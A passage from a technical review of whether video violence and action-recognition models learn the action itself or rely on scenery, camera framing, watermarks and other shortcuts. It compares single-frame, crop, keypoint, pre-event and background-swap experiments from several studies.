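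A still frame might be enough, because a fight can be recognisable without movement, as when two hockey players grip each other's jerseys with their gloves on the ice. If VGG16 had learned from RWF-2000 what grappling bodies look like, it would have learned part of the concept of violence, though not the part that involves movement.

The other explanation is camera framing. *Fight Detection from Still Images in the Wild* (2021) reports that the camera zooms in on the fights in Hockey Fight. A classifier could then separate fights from wide shots of play by detecting two large figures in the middle of the frame, without detecting aggression. Most cameras in RWF-2000 don't zoom, so VGG16 could hardly have learned from it that broadcasters zoom in on fights. But it could have learned that large, overlapping figures go with violence, and it would then score hockey close-ups highly too.

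VGG16 missed only 5% of the fights but flagged 43% of ordinary play as fights. These errors are compatible with both explanations. A network that responds to close shots would flag close-ups of play, and one that responds to grappling might flag body checks and scrambles for the puck. Sorting the false alarms by how near the players are to the camera would help decide between the two explanations.

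Framing may have helped VGG16 on hockey, since it did badly on Bus Violence, where the cameras are fixed and can't zoom in on a fight. The two single-frame networks were 51% to 54% accurate there, with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.58. After training on RWF-2000, a 3D convolutional network reached an AUC of 0.85, against 0.54 for VGG16. But the reason may just be that stills from a crowded bus show fights less clearly, and most of the video models did badly on Bus Violence too.

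Single frames do even better when the training and test clips come from the same dataset. *Fight Detection from Still Images in the Wild* reports 97% to 100% accuracy from one random frame per clip on Hockey Fight, Movies Fight and Violent-Flows. A near-perfect score on these datasets is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything about movement. On Surveillance Camera Fight, one frame gives 77% to 85%, above the 69% that Aktı and colleagues had reported for a video model, though the networks differ. Its makers wanted varied surveillance footage, and the lower single-frame scores suggest that they did remove some easy cues.

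### Movement without the scenery

Subtracting each frame from the next does the opposite, removing static scenery and keeping movement. Sudhakaran and Lanz found that these frame differences worked better as input than ordinary frames. If static scenery were a major shortcut in the training data, removing it should make a network learn something that transfers better to other datasets.

In 2022, Ciampi and colleagues trained six network designs on three sources with each kind of input and tested them on Bus Violence, which gives 18 comparisons. Frame differences gave higher accuracy in eight of the 18 and higher AUC in nine. On average, the AUC changed by less than 0.002, but it rose for some designs and fell for others. For example, ResNet 3D improved from 0.67 to 0.73 after training on RLVS, while one of the violence classifiers fell from 0.68 to 0.61 after training on Surveillance Camera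 Fight.

So static scenery was probably not the main obstacle to transfer in these tests. The evidence isn't decisive, because frame differences also lose useful information, such as the posture of someone who is briefly still, and that loss could have cancelled out a gain from removing the scenery. Frame differences also keep camera motion. When a camera shakes or pans, nearly every edge in the picture changes, so a shortcut based on camera motion would still be available and might be easier to learn.

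Islam and colleagues measured how much movement contributed to accuracy on held-out RWF-2000 clips. One half of their network received frame differences, and the other received frames with the clip's average frame subtracted, which fades the background but keeps some of the colour and texture of whatever moves. Accuracy was 88.25% with frame differences alone, 83.75% with the faded frames alone, and 89.25% with both. Islam and colleagues conclude that movement distinguishes violence better than appearance does.

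The 4.5-point gap is 18 of the 400 test clips, which is suggestive but not large. Neither half of the network received ordinary frames, so the experiment doesn't show how much the background would have added, but it does show that a model can do well on RWF-2000 with very little background. The same kind of input brought no consistent gain on new footage, so removing the background evidently isn't enough for good transfer.

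### People without their surroundings

A more selective approach keeps the people and removes the background. *What Do Interaction Representations Actually Measure?* (Ganesh, 2026) compares several ways of describing a video while keeping the rest of the system the same. It uses all 15 UCF-Crime test videos labelled as abuse, arrest, assault or fighting, and all 150 normal ones. It also uses 137 test videos of fighting or abuse and 299 normal ones from XD-Violence, whose makers tried to match the backgrounds of violent and non-violent videos.

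Software detected and tracked people in every second frame and drew a box around each. The crudest description reduced a frame to seven numbers calculated from these boxes:

- the number of people
- the smallest distance between two people
- the average distance between them
- the fastest rate at which two people approach each other
- how directly one person moves towards another
- the largest overlap between two boxes
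- the greatest relative speed

Ganesh divided distances and speeds by people's height so that zooming in wouldn't change them. These numbers contain no information about the place or people's arm movements.

The other two descriptions came from DINOv2, an image network that Ganesh used without further training. In one, DINOv2 processed only the region of the frame that contained the tracked people. In the other, it processed the full frame. Each description went into a detection head of the same design, a small network that reads the frames in order and produces a risk score. The head learned from one label per video. Ganesh trained and tested it on different videos from the same benchmark, so these are held-out results:

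| Input to the detection head | AUC on UCF-Crime | AUC on XD-Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Seven numbers from the boxes | 0.685 | 0.829 |
| Crop around the people | 0.892 | 0.924 |
| Full frame | 0.907 | 0.959 |

On XD-Violence, the full frame scored 0.028 to 0.048 higher than the crop in all four training runs. On UCF-Crime the two were indistinguishable, which is unsurprising with only 15 violent videos. Cropping to the people involved didn't help on either benchmark, which is odd if the score mainly reflects what people do to each other, since the crop shows this at least as clearly as the full frame.

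The extra information in the full frame isn't necessarily a surface cue, though. It can include signs of violence that the crop leaves out, such as an overturned table or fleeing bystanders the tracker missed. The crop also contains more than people, because Ganesh used one region covering everyone tracked. If two people stand at opposite edges of the picture, that region includes most of the background. When the tracker finds nobody, the crop provides no information, while the full frame is always available. In 30 of the 165 UCF-Crime videos, the tracker never found a usable pair of people.

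Cropping can clearly help on other data. *Vi-SAFE* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a detector to extract the regions with people before classifying RWF-2000 clips. Accuracy was 88%, compared with 77% for the same type of classifier without the detector. The baseline may have been weak, since another paper lists 81.5% for that classifier on RWF-2000. Even so, the gain is much larger than the 0.2 to 0.8 points that Senadeera and colleagues found with their merged datasets.

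Differences between the datasets may explain why Ganesh found no such gain. In RWF-2000, the surroundings probably reveal little about the label, so cropping loses little and enlarges small, distant figures. In UCF-Crime and XD-Violence, violent and normal videos come from different source videos, so cropping may remove cues that help the score. Nobody has tested this by running one cropping method on all three datasets.

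### Only the joints

Models based on body keypoints discard far more of the video than a crop does. A pose estimator marks the position of joints such as wrists, elbows and knees in each frame, and the classifier receives only those coordinates. *DIFEM* (Mittal, Basak and Gautam, 2024), the paper with the 81.5% figure, describes an extreme version that uses 11 joints and reduces each clip to five numbers. Three are the mean, maximum and variance of the joints' speed. The other two summarise how often one person's joints fall inside the box around another person.

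With these five numbers, a random forest (a vote among 100 simple decision trees) was 96.5% accurate on RWF-2000, 98.8% on Hockey Fight and 96.3% on Violent-Flows. The first figure is higher than the 94.5% that Senadeera and colleagues reached with a much larger network. Mittal and colleagues also tested the two kinds of measurement separately:

| Input | RWF-2000 | Hockey Fight | Violent-Flows |
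|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of joints | 91.0% | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| Overlap between people | 86.0% | 82.6% | 73.2% |
| Both | 96.5% | 98.8% | 96.3% |

Overlap was least useful in Violent-Flows, where people in peaceful crowds are also close together. This matches Serrano Gracia and colleagues' earlier finding that a few measurements of moving patches were enough to classify nearly all of Movies Fight correctly. A model can get a very high score on held-out data without faces, objects or scenery.

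Such a model has not necessarily learned violence. Mittal and colleagues show that it missed a violent clip because people moved little, and flagged harmless clips because people walked with long strides. A rule based on the amount of movement would make the same mistakes. They conclude that joint movement is the most important feature in violence datasets, but this may reflect the datasets as much as violence itself. They tested only within each dataset, so their results don't show whether the five numbers would work on footage from a bus.

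Keypoints also carry some surface cues. The speed formula measures how far a joint moves across the picture and, unlike Ganesh's measurements, doesn't divide by the person's height. If a camera zooms in until people look twice as large, their joints appear to move twice as fast. The zoom on hockey fights would therefore raise the speeds even if the players moved no faster, and so would a panning camera. Pose estimation errors also depend on the scene. *From Skeletons to Semantics* (2026) notes that crowds, shadows and background structures can corrupt the extracted skeletons. In *Improving Video Violence Recognition with Human Interaction Learning* (2023), which also uses only skeleton points, accuracy was lower on crowd footage than on hockey or film fights.

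Ganesh's own results with joints were far worse. A linear probe, a linear classifier trained on summary statistics for each video, reached an AUC of 0.72 with the seven numbers from the boxes but only 0.58 to 0.64 with three hand-designed descriptions of the joints. A small network that learned its own description from the joints reached 0.63. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, but there was no sign that joints worked better than boxes.

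Ganesh's results probably differ from those of Mittal and colleagues because the tasks differ. Mittal and colleagues used short clips, and the fight usually takes up much of a violent clip. UCF-Crime videos last minutes, the violence may occupy only a small part, and the subset includes arrests and quiet abuse. Joints are also harder to locate in distant or blurry footage. Ganesh concludes only that this benchmark can't show whether poses contain information about violence.

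### Footage from before the violence

The success of the full frame led Ganesh to a more radical test, which removes the violence itself. UCF-Crime and XD-Violence mark when the violence begins in each test video. Ganesh cut every violent video at that point and kept only the earlier footage, still labelled violent. A model that depends on the event should now do no better than guessing. The measure is

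retained separation = (AUC_pre − 0.5) / (AUC_full − 0.5),

where AUC_full is the score with complete videos and AUC_pre the score with the shortened ones. Subtracting 0.5 removes what guessing would achieve. If the AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.80, for instance, the retained separation is 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%.

Cutting the violent videos creates a new cue, because they become shorter than the normal ones. Ganesh therefore also shortened each normal video, to a length drawn at random from the lengths of the shortened violent videos. This control made a large difference. For the full frame on XD-Violence, the linear probe retained 98% of its separation without it and 70% with it. These are the results with the control, together with the AUCs that they imply for the detection head:

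| Input | Benchmark | Retained, linear probe | Retained, detection head | Implied AUC before the violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven numbers | UCF-Crime | 79% | 84% | 0.66 |
| Crop around the people | UCF-Crime | 82% | 70% | 0.77 |
| Full frame | UCF-Crime | 91% | 83% | 0.84 |
| Seven numbers | XD-Violence | 46% | 39% | 0.63 |
| Crop around the people | XD-Violence | 57% | 50% | 0.71 |
| Full frame | XD-Violence | 70% | 71% | 0.83 |

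The implied AUCs are approximate because they combine averages over four training runs, but they are useful because the percentages can mislead. The seven numbers retained 84% on UCF-Crime, but their original performance was low, and an AUC of 0.66 is weak. The full frame on XD-Violence retained a smaller share but still reached an AUC of about 0.83 without any violence to detect.

Retention was lower throughout on XD-Violence, as expected if matching the backgrounds had removed some cues but not all. The UCF-Crime percentages are much less certain. The 84% is a ratio of two uncertain AUCs. With 15 violent videos, an AUC of 0.685 has a standard error of about 0.08, compared with about 0.02 for the corresponding XD-Violence result.

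Ganesh then looked at the footage. In one UCF-Crime video of a fight, a title card naming the video's subject fills the whole period before the violence. In a video of an assault, a platform's watermark is visible in every frame of the 39 seconds before the violence. The normal videos, which come from surveillance footage, have neither. Both are cues to where a video came from, and a model could use them without any information about people's behaviour.

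These two videos can account for only a small part of the result. If a cue moves one of 15 violent videos from an average position to the top of the ranking, the AUC rises by 0.5 / 15, or 0.033. Two such videos would add about 0.067, but the AUC for the full frame was about 0.34 above chance before the violence. A watermark also can't explain the results for the seven numbers, because they describe only the people. Ganesh doesn't claim that such artefacts explain everything, and suggests that viewpoint, resolution, compression and type of scene may also differ between the classes.

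### Build-up as evidence

One objection is that fights often start with an argument, a shove or someone walking quickly towards someone else. A model that responds to these signs has learned something useful about violence, and an early-warning system should respond to them. *Can We Anticipate Violence?* (Penchala, Mujawar and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which human observers predicted dangerous incidents from surveillance footage more often than chance.

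Ganesh accepts that some of the retained separation may be legitimate and that the test can't distinguish build-up from source cues, but gives three reasons to think that much of it isn't evidence of the event. The seven hand-designed numbers retained about as much separation as the large image network, so the result doesn't depend on a powerful model detecting subtle warning signs. Most of the footage Ganesh inspected showed no visible warning signs. Title cards and watermarks also reveal the label without giving any information about what will happen.

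The argument from the seven numbers is the weakest. They include how close people are and how fast they approach each other, which a build-up would change. Their retention was also comparable only on UCF-Crime. On XD-Violence it was 39% to 46%, against about 70% for the full frame. But that difference also supports Ganesh, because if build-up were the main source of the score, measurements of approach and distance should have had relatively high retention. Instead, retention was highest for the full frame, which has the most information about the place and the picture quality. Facial expressions and threatening postures could still explain part of the full frame's advantage.

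The inspection is better evidence, but it covered only ten videos, five from each benchmark. Ganesh chose those with the least time before the marked start, because a late label would matter most there. None of the five XD-Violence windows showed visible violence. Three of the UCF-Crime windows also showed none, but in another the fight had already started. So some labels are late, but probably not enough to produce the whole effect. But a window without visible violence can still show people squaring up, so the argument would be stronger if a second person judged the windows for signs of tension.

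Penchala and colleagues look for warning signs in footage from before the violence. They reviewed XD-Violence videos by hand, kept only what came before each incident, and graded 443 clips as no, low, medium or high risk. Their models had to separate the no-risk clips from the rest. The best model used faces, sound and body movement, and reached an AUC of 0.964 on 91 test clips. Face crops alone gave up to 0.952, body movement alone 0.862 and sound alone 0.788.

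They take these results as evidence that behaviour before an incident indicates the risk of violence. The average predicted score offers some support, since it rose from low to medium to high risk even though training used only two classes. A cue shared equally by all the risky clips wouldn't produce that pattern.

The labels limit what the experiment can show about anticipation. The annotators graded clips by visible and audible signs, such as raised voices, weapons and people preparing to strike, while the no-risk clips show calm people. A model that recognises these signs can match the annotators' judgement of how threatening a scene looks, but it may not be able to predict which of two equally tense scenes will turn violent.

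The cues that Ganesh found could also contribute to these scores. Penchala and colleagues kept clips from the same video on one side of the split, which prevents a model from recognising a particular video. If risky clips tend to come from films, however, a model could still learn that pattern, since a face crop shows the picture's lighting and sharpness as well as the expression. Clip length also varies with how much warning there was, and the models receive shorter clips with padding. Length was enough to inflate one of Ganesh's figures from 70% to 98%, and Penchala and colleagues don't report testing whether it affects their results.

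The two studies are compatible, since some footage from before a fight shows real warning signs and some reveals its label through a watermark. Comparing footage from shortly before the violence with footage from several minutes earlier in the same videos could show how much each contributes. Warning signs should become stronger as the violence approaches, but a watermark or camera position usually stays the same.

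A dataset can also be built so that source cues don't help. In the dataset of Qi and colleagues, most non-fight clips come from the same videos as the fights, so a watermark appears in both classes. Some of these clips show people throwing punches that don't land, running at each other without contact, or being pulled apart after a fight. A model that responds to the build-up to a fight might be very useful to a security guard, but it would be wrong about many of these clips by the dataset's definition.

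### What a removal test can establish

Nearly all of these experiments train a new model on the reduced footage, which tests whether the remaining cues are enough for a given score, not whether a model trained on complete footage relies on them. VGG16 reached an AUC of 0.87 on hockey from still frames, but SlowFast may have used different features of the same clips. Ganesh seems to have shortened the videos for training as well as testing, in which case the same limit applies to the separation that remained.

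The percentage of separation retained after removing the event doesn't show how much of the original score came from source cues. Suppose that source cues alone would give an AUC of 0.87, the violent event alone 0.95, and both together 0.96. Removing the event would retain 0.37 / 0.46, or 80%, of the separation, and removing the source cues would retain 0.45 / 0.46, or 98%. These figures add up to far more than 100% because the two kinds of evidence mostly identify the same videos as violent. A model that retains 80% without the event could therefore have relied almost entirely on the event when it was present. Ganesh writes that cues from before the event account for most of the linear probe's separation, but the test doesn't establish this.

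Researchers can test what a trained model relies on by deleting things from its test clips without retraining it. But a street with grey rectangles where the people were is unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy might drop because the picture is strange and not because the people are missing. Replacing the background instead of deleting things partly avoids this problem.

A removal test is more conclusive when the score drops sharply, because the remaining cues then can't be enough to explain a good result. In 2022, SlowFast trained on Surveillance Camera Fight had an AUC of 0.90 on Bus Violence, while the two single-frame networks trained on the same data reached only 0.51 and 0.55. Unless a better image network could find much more in the same frames, SlowFast's result depended on something a single frame doesn't show, which could be the movements of a fight or just the amount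 of movement.

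## Tests that separate the action from the scene

SlowFast's good result on Bus Violence could come from recognising fights or from measuring movement. Non-violent clips with fast movement and physical contact (hard negatives) help distinguish the two. Other tests keep the action the same but change the setting, to see whether the model's prediction changes.

### Hugs, high fives and clapping

Sernani and colleagues made the AIRTLab dataset because hugs, claps and high fives had caused false alarms in a violence classifier they built earlier. They trained three models on its acted clips. Two use features from C3D, a 3D convolutional network pretrained to recognise sports. One of these feeds the features to a support vector machine, a simple classifier, and the other feeds them to extra network layers. The third model is a recurrent network trained from scratch.

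All three misclassified a larger share of harmless pieces of video than of violent ones. The support vector machine had an average false alarm rate of 5.9% and a miss rate of 2.9%. The recurrent network's false alarm rate was about 5%, judging by its other published averages. The gap was widest for the version with extra layers, which flagged 28 of 232 harmless pieces (12%) and missed 6 of 476 violent ones (1.3%).

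Sernani and colleagues take the excess of false alarms as a sign that their hard negatives work as intended. They also say it may arise because about two thirds of the pieces are violent. A network trained on such a mixture tends to classify uncertain cases as violent. On Hockey Fight, where the classes are equal in size, neither kind of error clearly predominated. But on Violent-Flows, whose peaceful crowds were not chosen to resemble violence, the recurrent network had a false alarm rate of 31% and a miss rate of 5%. So false alarms can outnumber misses even without deliberate hard negatives.

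The low error rates on AIRTLab are also weak evidence that the networks can classify hugs correctly elsewhere, because they were trained on the same kinds of gesture and usually on other pieces of the test clips. Training a classifier on street fights and testing it on AIRTLab would be more informative. In the reverse experiment, the small network that Hasibuan and colleagues trained on AIRTLab flagged 65% of the everyday activities in RLVS as violent, so training on hugs filmed in one room did little to prevent false alarms elsewhere.

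Some easy cues probably remain in AIRTLab as well. The actors in the violent clips beat each other with a cane, stab and shoot, while the harmless gestures need no such props, so a network could classify part of the dataset correctly by detecting a weapon. The violent clips are also play-fighting, since nobody gets hurt. A classifier trained on them learns to call play-fighting violent, and AIRTLab can't show whether it could tell a playful scuffle from a real one. That would be harder than recognizing a hug as harmless, because the movements and contact are nearly the same and people have to judge from force, faces and what happens next.

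### A man punching the air

CUE-Net wrongly flagged a clip of a man who was punching without really fighting. Senadeera and colleagues take this error as support for the idea that their network has learned what violent actions look like. That is plausible, since a rule based only on the street or the camera would not be especially likely to flag this clip. But the network could also have flagged it because the place resembles those where fights occur in the training clips. Footage of the same man standing still in the same spot would help to decide between these explanations. If CUE-Net flagged that too, the punches had little to do with the error.

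If the punches caused the false alarm, the network has learned a cue much closer to violence than the type of street. It still hasn't learned to recognise violent behaviour, because it responds to the arm movements even when there is no fight. A shadow-boxer in a park would cause the same false alarm, and a drummer or someone beating a carpet might too, depending on how specific the network's rule is.

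Senadeera and colleagues also conclude from CUE-Net's errors that it is better at learning the specifics of violent actions. It flagged 15 non-violent clips as violent and missed 8 violent ones. (They report 24 errors in total, but these counts add up to 23.) If each of the 23 errors were equally likely to be of either kind, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. A slightly low threshold for classifying a clip as violent would also produce this pattern.

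Their other example is a mislabelled RLVS clip of a tennis match, which CUE-Net correctly classified as non-violent. A network that flagged any fast arm swing would have got this clip wrong, so the example is evidence against the simplest motion rule. Senadeera and colleagues write that it strongly shows that CUE-Net has learned the dynamics of violent actions, but either the wide distance between the players or the marked court would be enough to classify the clip correctly.

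### Pasting people onto other backgrounds

To test whether a model's answer depends on the place, one would ideally film the same action in many places. Chung, Wu and Russakovsky, in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation*, describe a cheaper way. Their Human-centric Analysis Toolkit (HAT) edits existing clips:

1. A segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to people in every frame of a clip.
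2. HAT picks a clip of a different action, and an inpainting network erases the people from it and fills the gaps with plausible background.
3. HAT pastes the people from the original clip onto this empty background, frame by frame.

The result might show someone bending over backwards in a snowmobiling scene. HAT calculates two scores. Swap Human Accuracy is the share of edited clips that a model labels with the person's action, here bending back. Swap Background Error is the share it labels with the action that matches the background, here snowmobiling. The scores needn't add up to 100%, because the model can choose some other action.

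Chung and colleagues tested 74 networks trained to recognize the 400 actions in the Kinetics dataset, using clips that showed a person doing one action against the background of another. On average, the networks named the person's action in 16.8% of the clips and the background's action in 29.5%. Random guessing would name each 0.25% of the time, so both the person and the background influenced the answers, and the background's influence was evidently strong.

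The networks also did surprisingly well on the empty backgrounds, where they kept about 70% of their original accuracy. One version of SlowFast fell from 76.6% to 53.5%. But these clips contain more than scenery, because HAT treats anything a person holds as background. A mug, for example, stays in the picture after the person drinking from it is removed.

Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, used HAT's edited clips to compare different types of model. CLIP and SigLIP2 are networks pretrained to match pictures with text. They received only the middle frame of each clip and chose the best match among the 400 action names. Slow-Only, a video classifier, is the slow pathway of SlowFast by itself. The video-language model InternVL3 chose from five answers, namely the person's action, the background's action and three others picked at random. Zhou and colleagues gave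 the other models the same five-way choice for comparison. The last column below is the person's score divided by the sum of the two scores:

| Model | Possible answers | Names the person's action | Names the background's action | Person's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 400 | 11.71% | 26.24% | 31% |
| CLIP | 400 | 4.32% | 15.07% | 22% |
| SigLIP2 | 400 | 4.06% | 20.01% | 17% |
| Slow-Only | 5 | 35.81% | 55.41% | 39% |
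| CLIP | 5 | 29.25% | 53.66% | 35% |
| SigLIP2 | 5 | 25.46% | 58.91% | 30% |
| InternVL3-8B | 5 | 40.29% | 48.84% | 45% |
| InternVL3-78B | 5 | 45.73% | 48.39% | 49% |

The larger InternVL3 model named the person's action almost as often as the action suggested by the background, while every other model clearly favoured the background. The share of answers naming the person's action is only comparable between models that had the same number of possible answers, since a shorter list alone raised CLIP's share from 22% to 35%.

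CLIP and SigLIP2 were also at a disadvantage because a single frame contains no movement. Their low scores for the person may be partly because posture alone wasn't enough to identify the action. When Zhou and colleagues gave InternVL3 more frames, it predicted the person's action more often and the background's less often. A larger version of the model improved only the score for the person.

The background affected CLIP's predictions far more for some actions than for others. When people appeared on a background from an ice-skating clip, CLIP predicted "ice skating" 69% of the time and never predicted what the person was actually doing. On backgrounds from clarinet clips, it never predicted "playing clarinet". Zhou and colleagues explain that the background has the most influence when the place is distinctive and consistently goes with one action.

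### Reducing the influence of the background

Zhou and colleagues tried several changes to Slow-Only, which they trained from scratch on 50 of the Kinetics actions. As well as ordinary and edited clips, they used Mimetics, a set of real videos of people miming actions away from the usual setting. These are some of the results:

| Version of Slow-Only | Accuracy on ordinary clips | Names the person's action | Names the background's action | Accuracy on mimed actions |
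|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.9% | 9.6% | 23.4% | 6.9% |
| Background blacked out | 23.5% | 23.3% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Original and blacked-out clips together | 51.5% | 12.8% | 19.8% | 8.3% |
| Extra training clips with swapped backgrounds | 46.6% | 14.7% | 14.4% | 10.2% |

Blacking out the background nearly eliminated the background errors but also halved the accuracy on ordinary clips, where the setting is useful evidence. Giving the network both versions of each clip avoided this loss, but most of the background errors remained.

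Training on swapped backgrounds reduced them more. Some of that gain could come from training on pasted images, since the test used similar ones. But accuracy also rose from 6.9% to 10.2% on videos of mimed actions, which contain no pasting. The network therefore seems to have relied less on the background, though 10.2% is a poor result with 50 possible answers.

Some of these improvements would barely show in held-out accuracy. Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025), in *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, trained a video transformer alongside a copy that received only shuffled or repeated frames. The training pushed the main network's features to be statistically independent of the copy's. On UCF101, the background score fell from 32.7% to 25.7% and the person score rose from 19.6% to 25.7%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 91.8%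 to 91.3%.

For video-language models, Zhou and colleagues changed the written instruction instead. With a neutral question, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini named the person's action 39.1% of the time and the action the background suggested 51.4% of the time. When told to consider only the person and ignore the surroundings, it scored 40.9% and 47.0%. They then had another model, GPT-4.1, write and revise 20 instructions, and the best gave 46.7% and 41.6%. The wording can shift the balance, but it doesn't control what the model uses. Even when told to look only at the background, GPT-4o mini named the person's action in 35.8% of the clips.

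### Still backgrounds and frozen people

HAT's backgrounds always suggest a wrong action. A gentler test replaces the background with a still picture unrelated to any of the actions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, made such clips, called SCUBA, with photographs of places, computer-generated paintings and patterns of wavy stripes. The person and the movement stay the same, so a model that doesn't need the background should still classify the action correctly.

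A model could still name the action from the person's appearance, such as a cyclist's helmet or an archer's bow. Li and colleagues therefore made a companion test, SCUFO, which repeats one frame from each SCUBA clip so that nothing moves. A model that still names the action must be using clothes, objects or posture, so a lower SCUFO score is better. They combine the two tests in a measure called contrasted accuracy, which counts a clip as correct only if the model is right on the moving version and wrong on the frozen one.

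These are the results for a small Video Swin Transformer on HMDB51, with standard training and with three methods meant to reduce its reliance on such cues:

| Training | Ordinary clips | SCUBA (moving) | SCUFO (frozen) | Contrasted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9% | 43.9% | 20.5% | 27.8% |
| FAME | 73.8% | 51.4% | 26.9% | 29.7% |
| StillMix | 74.8% | 51.8% | 13.4% | 40.3% |
| ALBAR | 72.8% | 53.5% | 1.5% | 53.2% |

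FAME replaces the backgrounds of training clips. This improved results on SCUBA but also raised accuracy on the frozen clips, so the network seems to have come to rely less on places and more on people's appearance. Li and colleagues developed StillMix, which takes still frames from which a network can easily guess the action and blends them into training clips of other actions, so that such frames stop being reliable clues.

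*ALBAR* (Fioresi, Dave and Shah, 2025) introduces a training method of the same name that pairs each clip with a frozen version of itself. Training rewards the network for predicting the correct action from the moving clip, penalises it for doing so from the frozen one, and pushes its prediction for the frozen clip towards equal probabilities for all actions. This nearly doubled contrasted accuracy compared with standard training.

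Most of that gain comes from the frozen clips, where training penalised correct answers. On the moving clips, ALBAR was 9.6 points more accurate than standard training but only 1.7 points more accurate than StillMix. An experiment in the same paper shows that contrasted accuracy can be misleading. When Fioresi and colleagues used only the penalty for correct answers on frozen clips, contrasted accuracy rose from 27.8% to 42.3%, although SCUBA accuracy fell from 43.9% to 42.3%. They found that the network had still learned the static cues and used them to pick a wrong answer. Pushing the probabilities towards equality is meant to prevent this.

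Fioresi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes static information is never useful. This assumption would be questionable for violence, because a single frame of one person holding a knife to another's throat is good evidence. A classifier that had to be uncertain about such a frame would perform worse.

The ALBAR paper also reports a test on UCF-Crime, which is the closest any of these background studies comes to violence. An existing detector of unusual events used features from a video network trained on HMDB51 with or without ALBAR. The detector's AUC was 0.849 with ALBAR and 0.824 without. The improvement is modest, and UCF-Crime includes many events that aren't violent. Ganesh also found title cards and watermarks in UCF-Crime. Since these don't move, features from ALBAR might contain less information about them, but the AUC alone can't show whether that happened.

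### The same movement in different places

Computer graphics can change the scene without cutting people out of the video. In *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026) applied recorded human movements from 20 actions to computer-generated bodies and rendered each movement unchanged in an autumn park, a grey city square and a bright stadium. They tested five networks pretrained on Kinetics.

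The networks recognised jogging and cartwheels about equally well in all three places, but their accuracy on golf and celebrating depended strongly on the place. The park biased them towards a few answers, such as golf, whatever the person was doing. This comparison uses the best of the five networks for each action and place, so accuracy could have varied more between places in the other networks.

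Camera distance also affected recognition. Networks did worse on whole-body movements such as cartwheels when the camera was about one metre away, because arms and legs left the frame. They recognised small movements such as drinking more easily from that distance than from six metres. A violence classifier could plausibly show the same pattern with kicks and slaps.

Băltărețu and colleagues focused on skin colour. They rendered the same movement with seven skin textures and found that the output of each of the three networks they examined sometimes changed when only the texture did. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, almost no pair of skin tones stood out from the rest, so the results aren't evidence of a consistent bias against one group. If a violence classifier were similarly sensitive to appearance, it could flag a shove by one person and miss an identical shove by another.

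Rendered footage can differ too much from a network's training footage for the network to classify it reliably, though. Two networks scored close to chance even with the most favourable camera and background, so Băltărețu and colleagues left them out of the skin-colour tests. One was X3D-XS, the design that Hasibuan and colleagues used for violence classification. For the remaining networks, comparing one rendered scene with another is still reasonable because all the scenes are artificial.

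### Cut edges and odd lighting

Pasted clips look artificial in other ways. The person may have hard edges, light from the wrong direction and feet that don't touch the ground, and these flaws alone could cause a network trained on real video to give wrong answers. But they don't explain why 29.5% of the answers in HAT's test matched the background.

These edits could make the background seem more important than it is. Cutting people out removes whatever they were holding or touching, while most of the new background stays intact. The person's action may therefore be harder to recognise than the action associated with the background, so comparing 16.8% with 29.5% does not fairly measure how much weight the networks normally give to each. As a control, HAT pastes people onto a background from another clip of the same action. The background then matches the action, so any loss of accuracy comes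 mainly from the editing.

Li and colleagues tested whether people could still recognise the actions in SCUBA clips. Online workers recognised them in 86% of the HMDB51 clips and 85% of the Kinetics clips, so the edited videos evidently contain enough information to identify the action. But the workers only had to say whether a clip showed a particular action, which is easier than the network's task of choosing from 51 or 400 actions. Comparing their 86% with the network's 44% therefore makes the network look worse than it is.

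Li and colleagues also tested the small Video Swin Transformer on ARAS, a collection of about 1,000 real videos of actions in unusual places. After training on Kinetics, it was 74.0% accurate on ordinary clips, 60.2% on ARAS (a drop of 14 points) and 41.7% on SCUBA's pasted clips (a drop of 32). The difference between the drops may be partly because an unusual place can still hint at the action, whereas wavy stripes can't. Pasted clips probably still exaggerate how badly a network would do in a new place. But the drop on real videos shows that the editing doesn't explain the whole problem.

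Cutting people out of their scenes carelessly can also make a test too easy. For UCF101, Li and colleagues cut people out with rectangular boxes, which left snow around the skiers. When Fioresi and colleagues used tighter outlines, the SCUBA accuracy of a network with standard training fell from about 42% to 19%. StillMix was ahead of ALBAR by 58% to 48% with the boxes, but ALBAR was slightly ahead, by 26% to 25%, with the tighter outlines.

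### Moving a fight to another place

None of these background studies tested a violence classifier. Testing one would be harder than testing a model of everyday actions, because violence usually involves at least two people in contact.

HAT marks all the people in a frame as one region, so it doesn't have to separate two fighters who are gripping each other. But that region also includes bystanders, so a watching crowd would move to the new background along with the fight. For the blacked-out clips, Zhou and colleagues used a different procedure that keeps only the person the software detects most confidently. In a fight, it could keep the attacker and delete the victim. Fioresi and colleagues had a similar problem with a fencing clip and added the opponent to the cut-out, which suggests that careful checking can make such clips usable.

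Objects and surroundings are more difficult. HAT cuts out people but not the objects they hold, so an attacker with a knife or a baseball bat would swing an empty hand. Someone pushed against a wall would lean on nothing. HAT also requires people to fill between 5% and 50% of every frame, which left only 5,631 of the 19,877 Kinetics clips. Many surveillance clips would fail this requirement because they show fights at a distance. Rendering avoids the need to cut people out, but Băltărețu and colleagues used only one person per clip. Showing two bodies in contact would require recording their movements together.

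A violence classifier also has only two possible answers, so a wrong one gives little indication of its cause. Suppose it flags 90% of the original fights but only 50% after HAT pastes the people into quiet streets. The quiet streets might be responsible, or the editing might have made the fights unrecognisable. Pasting the same people into streets from other fight clips would help separate the two effects. If the classifier flagged 70% of those, the editing would account for about 20 of the 40 percentage points lost and the type of street for the other 20.

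Swapping the background could well have a smaller effect here than in the tests with everyday actions, because many Kinetics actions have a typical place, while several violence datasets have much the same settings in both classes. Fast movement and close contact are more likely shortcuts for a violence classifier, and swapping the background leaves both unchanged. Hard negatives, which here are nonviolent clips with fast movement or close contact, would be a more useful test of these shortcuts.

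## Evidence from inside the model

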